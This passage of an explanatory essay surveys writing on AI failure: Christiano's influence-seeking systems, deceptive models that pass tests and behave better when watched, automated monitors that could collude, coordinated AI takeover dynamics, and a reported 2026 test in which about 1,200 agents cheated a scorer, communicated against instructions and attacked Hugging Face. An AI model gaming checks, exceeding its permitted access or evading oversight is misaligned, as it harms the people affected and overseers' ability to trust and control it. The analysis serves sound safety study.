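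A footnote in the paper equates Christiano's "influence-seeking systems" with deceptively aligned mesa-optimizers. The two ideas are close, but Christiano's is broader. A mesa-optimizer is a single trained network, and the inner alignment problem lies entirely inside the machine learning system, so one company with one model could face it. Christiano's influence-seeking patterns could also be spread across many machines and firms.

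### Tests that reward pretence

Developers would try to test for influence-seeking and keep only the systems that seem well behaved. But as Christiano pointed out, if seeming nice brings a system influence, then seeming nice is the best strategy for an influence-seeker.

Developers might have 100 candidate systems, of which 50 aim to do their task, 30 are clumsy influence-seekers and 20 are influence-seekers that pretend well. A test that catches all the clumsy ones leaves 70 systems. The test helps by cutting the share of influence-seekers from 50% to about 29%. But all the remaining influence-seekers are good at pretending, and the developers will no longer see the blunders that might have warned them.

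Christiano called attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". They work only if the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge or understanding over the influence-seeker. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the immune systems, like the audits in the first story. If they use machine learning to do that, the same selection pressure could lead the automated immune systems to seek influence too, and they might then have their own reasons to let a problem pass.

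Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, gave some reasons for "careful optimism" in the comments under *What failure looks like*. On the first story, he suggested that human values might be a complex combination of easily measured goals and models of the world, in which case proxies could represent them. On the second, he suggested that influence-seeking might take more computation than straightforward behaviour, so developers could partly suppress it by favouring systems that use less. He thought something similar happens in human minds, where patterns that try to take over the whole mind are held back by limits on thinking time and other stabilising forces. He didn't know whether any of this would keep working as systems became more powerful.

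Hubinger and colleagues similarly thought that a penalty on computing time should put a deceptive system at a disadvantage, because it has to look for opportunities to defect as well as do its task. But they didn't know how much extra time this would take, and on a complex task it might be little compared with the time needed for the task itself. They also warned that a time penalty can favour systems that pursue an easily computed stand-in for the base objective, because working out what really serves the objective takes longer. A developer who followed Kulveit's suggestion might therefore get fewer schemers but more systems that pursue such stand-ins.

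They expected a deceptive system to look for signs of whether it was still in training. Even a system that couldn't tell might gain by sometimes defecting at random. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that some language models do behave better when they appear to believe they are being tested. Whatever the cause, this makes a good test result less reassuring. But it is weak evidence of a hidden long-term goal, because a model could have learned that certain kinds of prompts call for caution.

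### From small failures to a cascade

At first, Christiano's influence-seeking systems gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless. They make money for their owners, give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them, and try to help people feel happy. Occasionally, one fails badly. An automated company takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and defends itself when officials try to shut it down. It may be hard to tell whether such a system is still pursuing a broken proxy or has abandoned it, and Christiano saw no clear line between the two.

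People would probably understand the general danger but struggle to say how big it was, and precautions could be expensive, so they might wait for a clear warning. If they were good at stopping small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized failure that could serve as that warning.

Christiano's later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), explained how fixing misbehaviour could make things worse. Each time developers catch a system misbehaving, they train it not to do that again. The system might learn to behave well, or it might learn to avoid only misbehaviour that people can catch and correct. In the second case, it would no longer try anything small. Christiano didn't know which of these a system would learn. He also thought that if these problems were real, researchers would probably get clear experimental evidence of them in advance.

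Meanwhile, society relies more and more on automation. Eventually it reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed at about the same time, which Christiano called a "correlated automation failure". Before that point, people would probably catch and replace a system that defected, so good behaviour is the best way for it to keep its influence. Beyond that point, it may gain more by securing a strong position after a catastrophe than by cooperating with existing institutions. This change in circumstances could lead a system to defect even if its goals stay the same.

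Christiano expected the catastrophe to come when society was already weakened, perhaps by a war between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would respond badly to the shock and make the disturbance larger. Other systems would then face situations unlike anything in their training and start to fail too. Frightened people would make mistakes, and the incentives that normally keep institutions working would break down.

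In its first hours, this might look like any other collapse of a complex, brittle system, and some of the failures might be just that. Engineers can repair a power grid after a blackout because the grid doesn't resist them, but in Christiano's story, people would face powerful influence-seeking systems after the catastrophe that they probably couldn't get rid of.

He also described a version without any obvious catastrophe. As armies, police forces and bureaucracies become more automated, leaders depend on complicated machinery to carry out their decisions. Military leaders then find that an order has no effect. They panic and order a strong response, but that order has to pass through the same machinery. Influence-seeking systems might also take control legally or by manipulation. When Carl Shulman pressed him about robot armies, Christiano conceded that "lots of obvious destruction" was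 an understatement for the violent version, but he maintained that the scenario in which an order has no effect was basically accurate. That scenario could happen in a country with one government and no foreign rivals.

### Why many systems would act together

A correlated failure needs many systems to fail at about the same time, and Richard Ngo didn't see why influence-seekers would do that. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and strengthen society's defences. He compared them to world leaders. The world might already be unable to recover if every leader launched a coup at the same moment, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely unless the leaders have strong ways to coordinate and to make commitments that would still bind them after the catastrophe.

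Wei Dai, another longtime writer on AI risk, wasn't sure either, but he suggested that systems with enough influence might come to see a catastrophe as a faster or more certain way to gain more. They might also expect humans to coordinate eventually and take back the influence they had lost. During a catastrophe, the systems could seize human resources, or people might hand them more power, hoping they would deal with the emergency.

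Dai also doubted that strong coordination was necessary. In China's Warlord Era, many military commanders became warlords in what he called a correlated "military commander failure", and he thought similar things had probably happened many times. In his view, world leaders today, especially in rich democracies, don't launch simultaneous coups because nothing they could do afterwards would serve their values better than using the power they already have.

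An example with invented numbers shows how far the two arguments conflict. Suppose a typical AI system has 1 unit of resources, and any system that joins a takeover ends up with 3 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A typical system that cares only about its expected resources will join if it thinks the chance of success is above one in three. A more influential system with 2.4 units will wait until the chance is above 80%, as Ngo's argument implies. But if both expect humans to take back half of what they have, staying out leaves the typical system with only 0.5 units and the influential one with 1.2. The required chances fall to about 17% and 40%. Ngo is still right that the influential system is more cautious, but Dai's point can make both much readier to act.

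Ngo replied that the key issue was whether the systems that would benefit from a catastrophe could coordinate to cause it while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company does now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country does.

The size of the systems matters because it determines how many have to cooperate. If a takeover needs 60 particular company-sized systems and each has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all 60 join is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. If it needs three country-sized systems, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%. These figures assume each system decides independently. If the 60 systems are copies of one model, like the bank's 1,000 copies, the chance that all 60 join could be close to 90%.

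Dai asked whether Ngo didn't expect the systems to eventually be able to coordinate if nobody solved alignment. The main alternative Dai could see was that influence-seekers would be so confident of eventually controlling most of the universe that they had no reason to "rock the boat" by taking what humans still had. He thought this would be almost as bad, because humanity would still lose most of what the future could offer.

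Ngo answered that they probably would reach that point, but he was very uncertain. He said the answer depended on whether attack or defence had the advantage, how many of the powerful systems were aligned, whether influence-seekers were willing to gamble, and what rules they set up among themselves. It also depended on how compatible their preferences were with human ones and how well people could understand the most important new science. He said he was mostly questioning whether things would turn out badly in this particular way.

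In his 2023 talk, Christiano gave a fuller account of how separate systems might act at the same time. He imagined a world in which AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If one misbehaves, the rest can stop it or alert people. But if they could take over by acting together, whether each should join depends on what it expects the others to do.

This gives two stable situations, much as in a human revolt or coup. Either every system expects the others to support human control and none defects, or every system expects the others to defect and they all do. A war could push the world from the first situation to the second by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems. A few early defections could have the same effect, because each makes success look more likely to the systems still waiting. The systems might also tell one another that it is time to defect. The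 easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer defections it would take to start one.

The commenter niplav questioned the timing. Influence-seekers that move first may gain an advantage, so some would be tempted to move too early. Their failed attempts would make people more likely to act against the rest.

Ngo later lowered his own credence in the scenario. When he returned to the post to quote its examples of influence-seeking systems, he found them "all very vague". He couldn't tell from the description of the cascade what the systems would be doing, or what distinguishes a recoverable shock from an unrecoverable one. He asked whether the systems would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. Christiano's later talk explains how defection could spread, but not how much the systems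 would need to control for the damage to be permanent.

### 1,200 agents in one company's test

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents acted together against their instructions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test. Each was supposed to work alone and break into a particular program by a specified method. The test's designers estimated that the specified method couldn't work for about 30–40% of the programs, though nobody had intended this.

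Staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to reconstruct what happened next. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal research model.

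The agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. They had quickly found a way to get the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't included such a check. The agents spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. AI models did that analysis, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully.

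This supports Christiano's claim that systems under selection may try to satisfy whatever test they think they face. It is much weaker evidence for his story about systems that seek influence. The agents collected passwords and computing resources, but largely to score well, which is closer to the route he told Maxwell he was less worried about. In a short summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

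The incident also bears on Ngo's question about coordination. After one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face's servers worked, participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the message board to over 90%, even though the agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. This resembles the pattern Christiano described in a later talk, where defection spreads once success looks likely.

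How much each agent had to lose also seems to have mattered. Some agents ran experiments for the group that would probably ruin their own chances. One had a large budget left and hesitated to end its run early, but it believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway and eventually decided the "sacrifice" was rational. Another agent abandoned an experiment because the risk to its own task was too high. These cases are consistent with Ngo's view that a system with more at stake will be more cautious, but some agents' caution didn't stop the attack.

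The agents' similarity may have made cooperation unusually easy. They often understood cryptic messages immediately, and METR suggests this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. An OpenAI researcher also said the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. Systems trained separately by rival companies might trust or understand one another less easily.

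This was a single/multi case, in which OpenAI was the only delegator and the agents were separate systems that it had meant to isolate from one another. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone. Some of the group's experiments would have been useless to a lone agent, because they produced results only after the agent that ran them had stopped. The number of systems therefore mattered a great deal, but the attack didn't require more than one delegator.

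The response was probably simpler because the agents had one owner. Hugging Face cut the agents off from its servers on 13 July. Agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's infrastructure, but OpenAI later deactivated the research model behind most of the attack. If 20 companies had each run that model, all 20 would have had to agree to switch it off. People could still recover, so the incident fell far short of the correlated failure in Christiano's story.

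### One computer or a whole economy

Christiano wrote that his concern doesn't depend on the details of machine learning. It requires only a large number of patterns that reason in sophisticated ways about the world, some of which seek influence. The reasoning could happen in a single computer or in "a whole economy of interacting agents". The trial and error that produces these patterns could come from a training algorithm or from engineers repeatedly adjusting an automated company to improve it.

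In the second case, the influence-seeking pattern may come from many AI systems together rather than from any one of them. For example, an automated company might run on 40 modest programs that do jobs such as setting prices, hiring contractors and lobbying officials. None of the programs seeks power, but the engineers keep whatever changes help the company grow, and after a few years the company as a whole behaves like an influence-seeker. Critch and Krueger's rule might count 40 systems in this company, while Christiano's argument is about the one pattern they form.

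The number of systems also affects how strong Ngo's objection is. If one system ran everything, it wouldn't have to coordinate with others, and there would be no rivals to police it. Many systems with different designs and goals might keep one another in check for a while. Having several states delegate to AI systems also adds a danger, since a war between them could be the shock that starts the cascade.

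Christiano thought that dividing the work into parts that people understand might help prevent influence-seeking from emerging. But he argued that once it exists, a "messy distributed world" gives it more and more opportunities to spread. For example, one company's inspectors may find an influence-seeking system and shut it down while a copy is still earning money for another company.

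## Wei Dai's five further scenarios

In both of Christiano's stories, the AI systems fail to do what people want. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai objected that AI risk has too many separate causes for one story to cover most of it, even one as broad as Christiano's. He listed five scenarios that the post left out or made hard to notice, including some in which every AI could do exactly what its owner asks.

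### Propaganda, private utopias and the old takeover

Dai's list begins with "AI-powered memetic warfare", a contest of ideas that "makes all humans effectively insane". He gave no details, but the word "warfare" suggests governments, parties or movements that each use AI to spread their own ideas. These groups delegate to AI systems that may serve them faithfully. Most of the victims are in their audience and delegated nothing. A single dictator with one system might also delude a whole population, so the scenario doesn't require rivals. But rivalry makes it harder to stop, because a party that goes back to honest argument may lose ground to the others.

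In another scenario, people split into groups that settle the universe with AI's help, each building its own utopia. Some of these utopias are terrible, and others waste most of what the group could have achieved. Dai blamed insufficient "metaphilosophical paternalism", meaning that the AIs do too little to protect people from their own philosophical mistakes. He had raised the underlying worry in *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (Dai, 2019), five weeks before Christiano's post.

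This failure can happen with just one group and one obedient AI. Adding groups changes how the damage is spread. If each group's utopia has an independent 20% chance of being terrible, a single group that decides for everyone has a 20% chance of ruining everything. With ten groups, there is an 89% chance that at least one utopia is terrible, but only about a one in ten million chance that all of them are.

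Dai still found the familiar takeover by a single AI quite plausible. It could happen if there were a large "hardware overhang", meaning far more computing power than existing AI programs could use well. The takeover would then need only one laboratory and one system, because whoever found the last missing idea could run a very powerful system almost at once.

The other two scenarios are about AIs that merge.

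### To trade or to merge

More than a decade earlier, Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, had compared AIs that want to cooperate to two companies choosing between trading and merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has information that the other lacks. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but lose more to managers and employees who pursue their own interests.

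Two AIs, A and B, could avoid both kinds of cost by building a third AI and giving it everything they own. The new AI would maximise *wU*ₐ + (1 − *w*)*U*ᵦ, where *U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ measure how well an outcome meets the goals of A and B, and *w* is the weight they agree to give A's goals. It would have no employees with interests of their own. A and B would need to check its goals only once, while building it, and Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

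Suppose A and B each have 100 units of resources and each uses 20 to guard against the other. Together they have 160 units left for their goals, while a merged AI would have all 200.

They would still have to bargain over *w*, which could be difficult. If a unit of resources adds two points to *U*ₐ or one point to *U*ᵦ, a merged AI with equal weights would spend all 200 units on A's goals, which B would not accept. A stable split is possible if each extra unit spent on a goal adds less than the one before. The two sides would have to bargain only once.

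Dai concluded that a society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. AIs that couldn't merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party verifying the change. He thought this process might stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left to verify a further change.

### One AI for a whole economy

Three months after commenting on Christiano's post, Dai published a version of the argument that doesn't depend on AIs with explicit goals combining. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) imagined a company staffed by copies of one AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can). All the copies try to do what the chief executive wants.

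Big companies have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more output. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies tend to stop growing at some point. Suppose a company has fixed costs of $1 million, and each worker adds $1 in coordination costs for every colleague. The cost per worker is then about 1,000,000/*n* + *n* dollars for *n* workers, which is lowest at 1,000 workers. If AI cuts coordination costs to a ten-thousandth of that, the best size rises to 100,000 workers. With no coordination costs, the cost per worker keeps falling as the company grows.

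Dai expected an AGI company to avoid almost all the friction that comes from people wanting different things. Its workers wouldn't shirk or hide information from one another, so it wouldn't have to pay for supervision. On efficiency grounds alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything.

Even mergers between monopolies could then make an economy more efficient. For example, one monopoly might make motors for $20 each, and another might turn them into pumps at no extra cost and sell 100 − *P* pumps at a price of *P* dollars. If the companies are separate, the motor maker earns the most by charging $60 per motor, and the pump maker then charges $80 and sells 20 pumps, for a combined profit of $1,200. If they merge and count each motor at the $20 it costs to make, the best price for a pump falls to $60, they sell 40, and the profit rises to $1,600, so customers and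 owners both gain.

Rohin Shah found the argument compelling for human-level AGI that does what its owner wants, but he pointed out that shared goals don't remove every coordination problem. At large companies, he had found coordination hard because the company's plan was too big and complex to understand, not because he disagreed with it. Dai answered that a company could let each division work almost like a separate firm, while a chief executive looks for the rare gains from coordinating them. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest hurt companies more than other coordination problems do. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had told him that even agents with identical values could coordinate badly.

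Copies of an AI may not have the same goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model, but each had its own score to protect. The company in Dai's scenario avoids this problem only because he assumed that every copy serves the same person.

Shah also noted that the argument doesn't seem to apply to an economy of specialised AI services, because conflicts of interest could arise between them. Dai agreed, and took this as a reason to expect competition to replace such services with a single AGI.

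Whether the result would be one system is debatable. Under Critch and Krueger's rule for counting, a million copies that work separately are a million systems. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, suggested that it might be useful to think of a group of cooperating agents as one AGI. Dai's argument depends on there being no system left with different goals that could resist the rest.

### Countries that say no

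In Dai's comment on Christiano's post, some countries try to stop AI-run companies from merging, for ideological or safety reasons. Others let one AI control their whole economy to get ahead. That AI eventually gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity and turns on it, so a single system takes over a world that had many owners and many systems.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had made a similar argument about software copies of human brains. He imagined groups of copies whose members would let themselves be deleted for the good of the group. A country could ban such groups, but one that allowed them could quickly become dominant if economies doubled every few weeks. Other countries would then have to drop their bans or risk being overpowered, unless some form of global government could control the competition.

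Fast growth would leave countries very little time to negotiate before a large gap opened between their economies. If two economies start out equal and one doubles every four weeks while the other doubles every five, the first is six times as large after a year. If they grew at 3% and 2.4% a year instead, which is about the same relative difference, that gap would take around 300 years to open.

Shah doubted that countries compete on efficiency, unless they compete militarily. An inefficient company goes bankrupt, but an inefficient country continues to exist, though its voters may choose a new government. In that case, governments are competing to please voters. Dai first replied that countries would ultimately compete for a say in the fate of the universe. Shah answered that governments would then have to foresee this contest and trust the argument enough to act on it. Dai conceded that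 he had oversimplified. He expected the pressure before that final stage to come from domestic politics, market forces, the pursuit of power and prestige, and war. He pointed out that many people in the West supported central planning when it seemed the Soviet economy might outperform theirs. He admitted that this example was also a reason to be wary of predicting the future from theory, as he was doing.

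They also disagreed about whether antitrust law would last. Shah expected existing institutions to keep companies from becoming too powerful, as they do now. Dai thought such institutions exist partly because huge companies are inefficient, so countries would have less reason to keep the institutions once AI removed the inefficiency. He accepted that fear of concentrated power would still give some countries a reason to do so.

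In a later post, Dai suggested that a country might nationalise its whole economy and put it under one AGI that serves "a supreme leader" or a small group. The number of people delegating would then fall from millions of owners to a handful, and everyone else could lose control of the future even if the AGI obeyed every order. Shah thought the argument should mainly make people worry more about lasting authoritarian regimes.

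### Values frozen too early

Dai thought the incentive to merge could also do damage by tempting owners to write their values down in a fixed form, because AIs without explicit goals might find it harder to coordinate. An AI whose owner can still change its goals is a risky partner, because the owner could alter the terms after the merger. Owners might also fix their values early to protect them from manipulation, for instance by the propaganda in Dai's first scenario.

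The AIs would then preserve values that people hadn't finished thinking about. A country that had frozen its values in 1800 might still have slavery. A single ruler could make the same mistake without merging with anyone, but competition among many owners would give even cautious ones a reason to hurry.

### What Christiano set out to explain

Christiano replied that Dai's merging economies and single-AI takeover were "risk factors" that would make the dangers in his post worse without changing their broad outline. He wanted to describe failure in a fairly ordinary world so that readers who doubted, for instance, a sudden jump in AI abilities wouldn't conclude that there was no risk. He considered propaganda, bad utopias and frozen values to be problems separate from intent alignment, though aligned AI might help people deal with them.

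This sorting seemed almost backwards to Dai. Merging happens because AIs can coordinate easily, which is separate from whether they do what their owners want. Propaganda that drives people insane seemed to him an extreme case of Christiano's own first story, in which persuading someone was an example of a measurable goal.

Both have a point about propaganda, because whether an AI is failing its delegator depends on whose AI does the persuading. A party's AI that deludes voters as the party wants is obeying its delegator. But a voter's own AI adviser fails the voter if it misleads them because developers trained it to win approval, as in Christiano's first story.

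Merging can also be either kind of problem. The AI in Dai's comment turns on humanity, so solving intent alignment would prevent that, and Christiano could reasonably treat merging as making an alignment failure worse. But an obedient AGI that runs a country for a supreme leader is dangerous even if intent alignment is solved.

Dai admitted that he had missed the sentence limiting the post to failures of intent alignment, partly because a bug had garbled its formatting on the site where he read it. He had read "what failure will look like" as covering any failure to prevent AI risk. He still worried that a vivid story about one risk would leave readers thinking it was the main or only one. He also asked what anyone should do differently depending on a problem's category, and Christiano didn't answer.

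### A list of 35 dangers

Four days after Christiano's post, Dai published a much longer list, *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (Dai and Kokotajlo, 2019). He spent a couple of hours on the first 26 entries, hoping to make the list complete enough that avoiding everything on it would remove most of the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI risk researcher, became a coauthor in January 2020 when he offered to maintain the list, which had 35 entries by August 2021.

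Christiano's two stories appear alongside philosophical errors and a misplaced minus sign in an AI's goals. Dai didn't sort the entries by the number of people or systems involved, and he acknowledged that some were causes or special cases of others. Most of them could happen with one owner and one AI. These are the clearest exceptions:

| Entry | What the danger requires |
|---|---|
| Too little global coordination | Several states or companies |
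| Extortion between AIs | At least two AI systems |
| People gradually lose influence because they and the AIs that serve them can't compete | Stronger rivals, such as AIs that don't serve people |
| Goal-directed AIs gain an advantage because they cooperate more easily | Several AI systems |
| Many powerful actors have the means and the motive to devastate civilisation (added in 2021) | Several delegators |

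Another entry from 2021 describes AI tools that would let any one of many people destroy the world, so each additional user makes that more likely.

The entry closest to Critch and Krueger's classification dates from June 2019, a year before their report. It is the failure to learn how to align AI "in the many-humans, many-AIs case", even if people have solved the case of one human and one AI. William Saunders, who suggested it, said he thought Critch had talked about this problem, so the entry probably reflects Critch's own thinking.

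Saunders's example was a merger that could go wrong even if every AI faithfully represented its owner. The AIs might agree to give more control of the future to the owners whose beliefs prove more accurate. Each AI would accept because it trusts its owner's beliefs and so expects its owner to gain control. Suppose two owners start with equal control, and one thinks a wet summer is 90% likely while the other says 30%. If control shifts in proportion to the probability each gave to what happened, the first owner has 75% after a wet summer. If they make the same forecasts the next year and that summer is also wet, the first owner has 90%, and the other is left with 10% because of two weather forecasts.

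## Two classifications from 2019: failures among several optimizers, and structural risk

Dai's list had a single entry for many humans and many AIs. Two other publications from early 2019 classified failures that require more than one actor. David Manheim, who works on AI safety and policy, sorted the ways systems that each pursue a goal can spoil one another's results. The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe described risks from the incentives AI creates for competitors.

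### Goodhart's law

Manheim started from Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. An example is the police force in the first story, which suppresses complaints to improve its score.

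*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. It uses *G* for the true goal and *M* for the measure that stands in for it. A "regulator", meaning anyone who selects by the measure, accepts only outcomes where *M* is above some threshold.

In the regressional variant, *M* is *G* plus random noise, so a high *M* is usually due in part to high noise. Suppose exam scores are skill plus luck, and both follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Someone who scores 4 has an expected skill of 2. A school that picks students by score gets less skill than it hoped for, but picking higher scorers still gets it better students.

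That comfort depends on how the noise is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, *M* and *G* become negatively correlated among the top scores. For example, if a few students saw the exam paper in advance, those just above the cutoff may have got there by skill, while those far above it probably cheated.

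The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In the causal variant, the regulator's action breaks the relationship. Someone who builds windmills wherever the wind is strongest may slow that wind.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with different goals. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

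### Five ways for optimizers to collide

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) expanded the case of several parties into its own classification. It appeared as a preprint in October 2018 and in a journal in April 2019, a few weeks after *What failure looks like*.

He defined a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could have done well acts in a way that hurts its own results, because of what other agents do. This can happen without malice. The definition covers only damage to the agents' own goals, so if two factories' AI systems both hit their targets while poisoning a river, neither has failed in this sense, even though the people downstream suffer.

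Manheim used poker to show why extra parties make prediction hard. By his count, a third player multiplies the number of possible deals by about a thousand, before anyone bets. Each player then has to work out what the others' bets reveal about their cards, and which bets are meant to mislead.

His first type of failure is accidental steering, in which several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them didn't expect. In one of his models, agent *i* contributes *x*ᵢ, and every agent's goal is worth *a* + Σ*x*ᵢ until the total reaches a threshold *T*. Above *T*, it is worth *a* − Σ*x*ᵢ. Suppose three fleets fish different parts of one sea, with *a* at zero and *T* at 100 tonnes. If each catches 30 tonnes, the result is worth 90 to each fleet. If each catches 35, the fish population collapses and the value drops to −105, although no fleet could have crossed the threshold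 alone.

Two simple pricing programs on Amazon similarly drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. If one program always charges 99% of its rival's price and the other always charges 125% of the first one's, each round multiplies the price by about 1.24, and a $50 book passes $20 million after 61 rounds. Both programs do exactly what their owners told them to. The spiral requires two programs, but both could belong to one careless seller with two accounts.

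In a coordination failure, agents clash even though their goals are compatible. Two institutes that both want to cure a disease might bid for time on the same equipment, and the owner divides the time in proportion to their bids. Each has $10 million. If both bid $6 million instead of $1 million, each still gets half the time, but together they have only $8 million left for research instead of $18 million. Manheim saw the same waste in the effort scientists put into applying for grants.

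In adversarial misalignment, an opponent exploits gaps in another agent's picture of the world. Electricity markets often use programs with known rules to set prices, and Manheim noted that Enron had legally manipulated such a market. For example, a grid might need 100 megawatts and pay every plant the price of the most expensive one it uses. A company owns two 50-megawatt plants that produce power for $20 per megawatt-hour, and the only backup plant charges $100. With both of its plants running, the company just covers its costs. If it closes one on the pretext of maintenance, the grid has to use the backup, and the company's remaining plant makes $4,000 an hour in profit.

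An opponent can also tamper with the evidence an agent learns from, which Manheim called input spoofing and filtering. Suppose 60 of a hotel's 100 guests give it five stars and 40 give it one, for an average of 3.4. Spoofing could mean adding 100 fake five-star reviews, which raises the average to 4.2. Filtering could instead mean persuading 30 of the unhappy guests not to post, which raises the average from 3.4 to 4.4 with only genuine reviews.

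The last type is goal co-option, in which an opponent controls the computer that an agent runs on or relies on. The opponent can rewrite the agent's goal, alter its output or change its training data. For instance, a fraudster with access to a bank's records could relabel some old frauds as honest payments, and the next version of the bank's fraud detector would learn to let similar frauds through.

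A commenter on *Multi-agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models* thought only accidental steering was new. To the commenter, coordination failure looked like a large prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off, and the other three types looked like versions of the principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has different aims. That seems largely right, but accidental steering is also the type closest to a disaster that nobody intended.

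Manheim counted optimizing agents, such as chess engines, trading programs or groups of fishermen, and did not count human delegators separately. A city that judges its police by complaints and an AI that hides the complaints could be two agents in his scheme, while Critch and Krueger would count one delegator and one system. Accidental steering can also happen under one delegator, as when the bank's 300 copies all approved loans in the same town. The three hostile types need an opponent, which will often belong to somebody else but could also be a delegator's own disobedient system.

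The classification is less useful for large numbers of parties, since most of its examples involve two. In an earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim acknowledged that there might be failures specific to three or more parties, but he couldn't find any.

He accepted the arguments that a single dominant AI was a more important existential risk than these failures, and he described the multi-agent failures seen so far as "minimally disruptive". But he expected them to get worse as systems became more sophisticated. Every agent has to work with a simplified model of the world, and the world includes other agents with simplified models of their own. Some safety methods would help with only part of the problem. For example, a "quantilizer" picks at random from its best-rated options instead of always taking the top one. This makes it less likely to push a measure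 too far by accident, but doesn't stop other agents from exploiting it.

Manheim complained that AI safety researchers paid little attention to such failures. Governments have since taken up the subject, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) separates failures in agent interaction from failures in governance. But according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the safety reports that companies publish with new models include hardly any tests of several agents together. The exceptions were some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5 and a benchmark called Vending Bench Arena.

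### Neither accident nor misuse

About five weeks before Christiano's post, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. An example of misuse is faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings.

"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" argues that the accident and misuse categories both focus on the last step before the harm, so policymakers try to stop a malicious person or make an engineer more careful. In many situations, though, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

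Their historical example was the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables meant that countries had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped cause a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the trains could have contributed to the war while running exactly as planned. Critch and Krueger also used that war as a warning, but they pointed to generals whose tactics hadn't caught up with machine guns and mustard gas.

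Zwetsloot and Dafoe called their approach a "structural perspective". They looked at how AI can change the environment in which people compete, and how that environment can change the way people build and use AI.

Nuclear deterrence is an example of the first direction. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and expects 80 to survive a surprise attack. It can wait when a warning is unclear. If a rival's AI becomes so good at tracking missiles and submarines that only five would survive, waiting is much more dangerous. Even a government that wants peace might then strike first in a crisis. The war could begin without any AI taking part in the fighting. This danger requires at least two governments, but a single AI system that works perfectly for its owner could create it.

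They saw a similar danger in cyber operations, where AI might help attackers more than defenders and push governments to break into each other's networks early. They also included economic changes, such as AI that favours big companies and produces monopolies, the effect Dai developed a few months later.

Their example of the second direction was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers did so because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

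The crash involved one company and one car, so structural risk is not the same as many-to-many delegation. Some of the pressure came from rival companies and some from career concerns inside Uber. Under Critch and Krueger's rule, it is debatable whether a company whose engineers and chief executive are at odds counts as one delegator.

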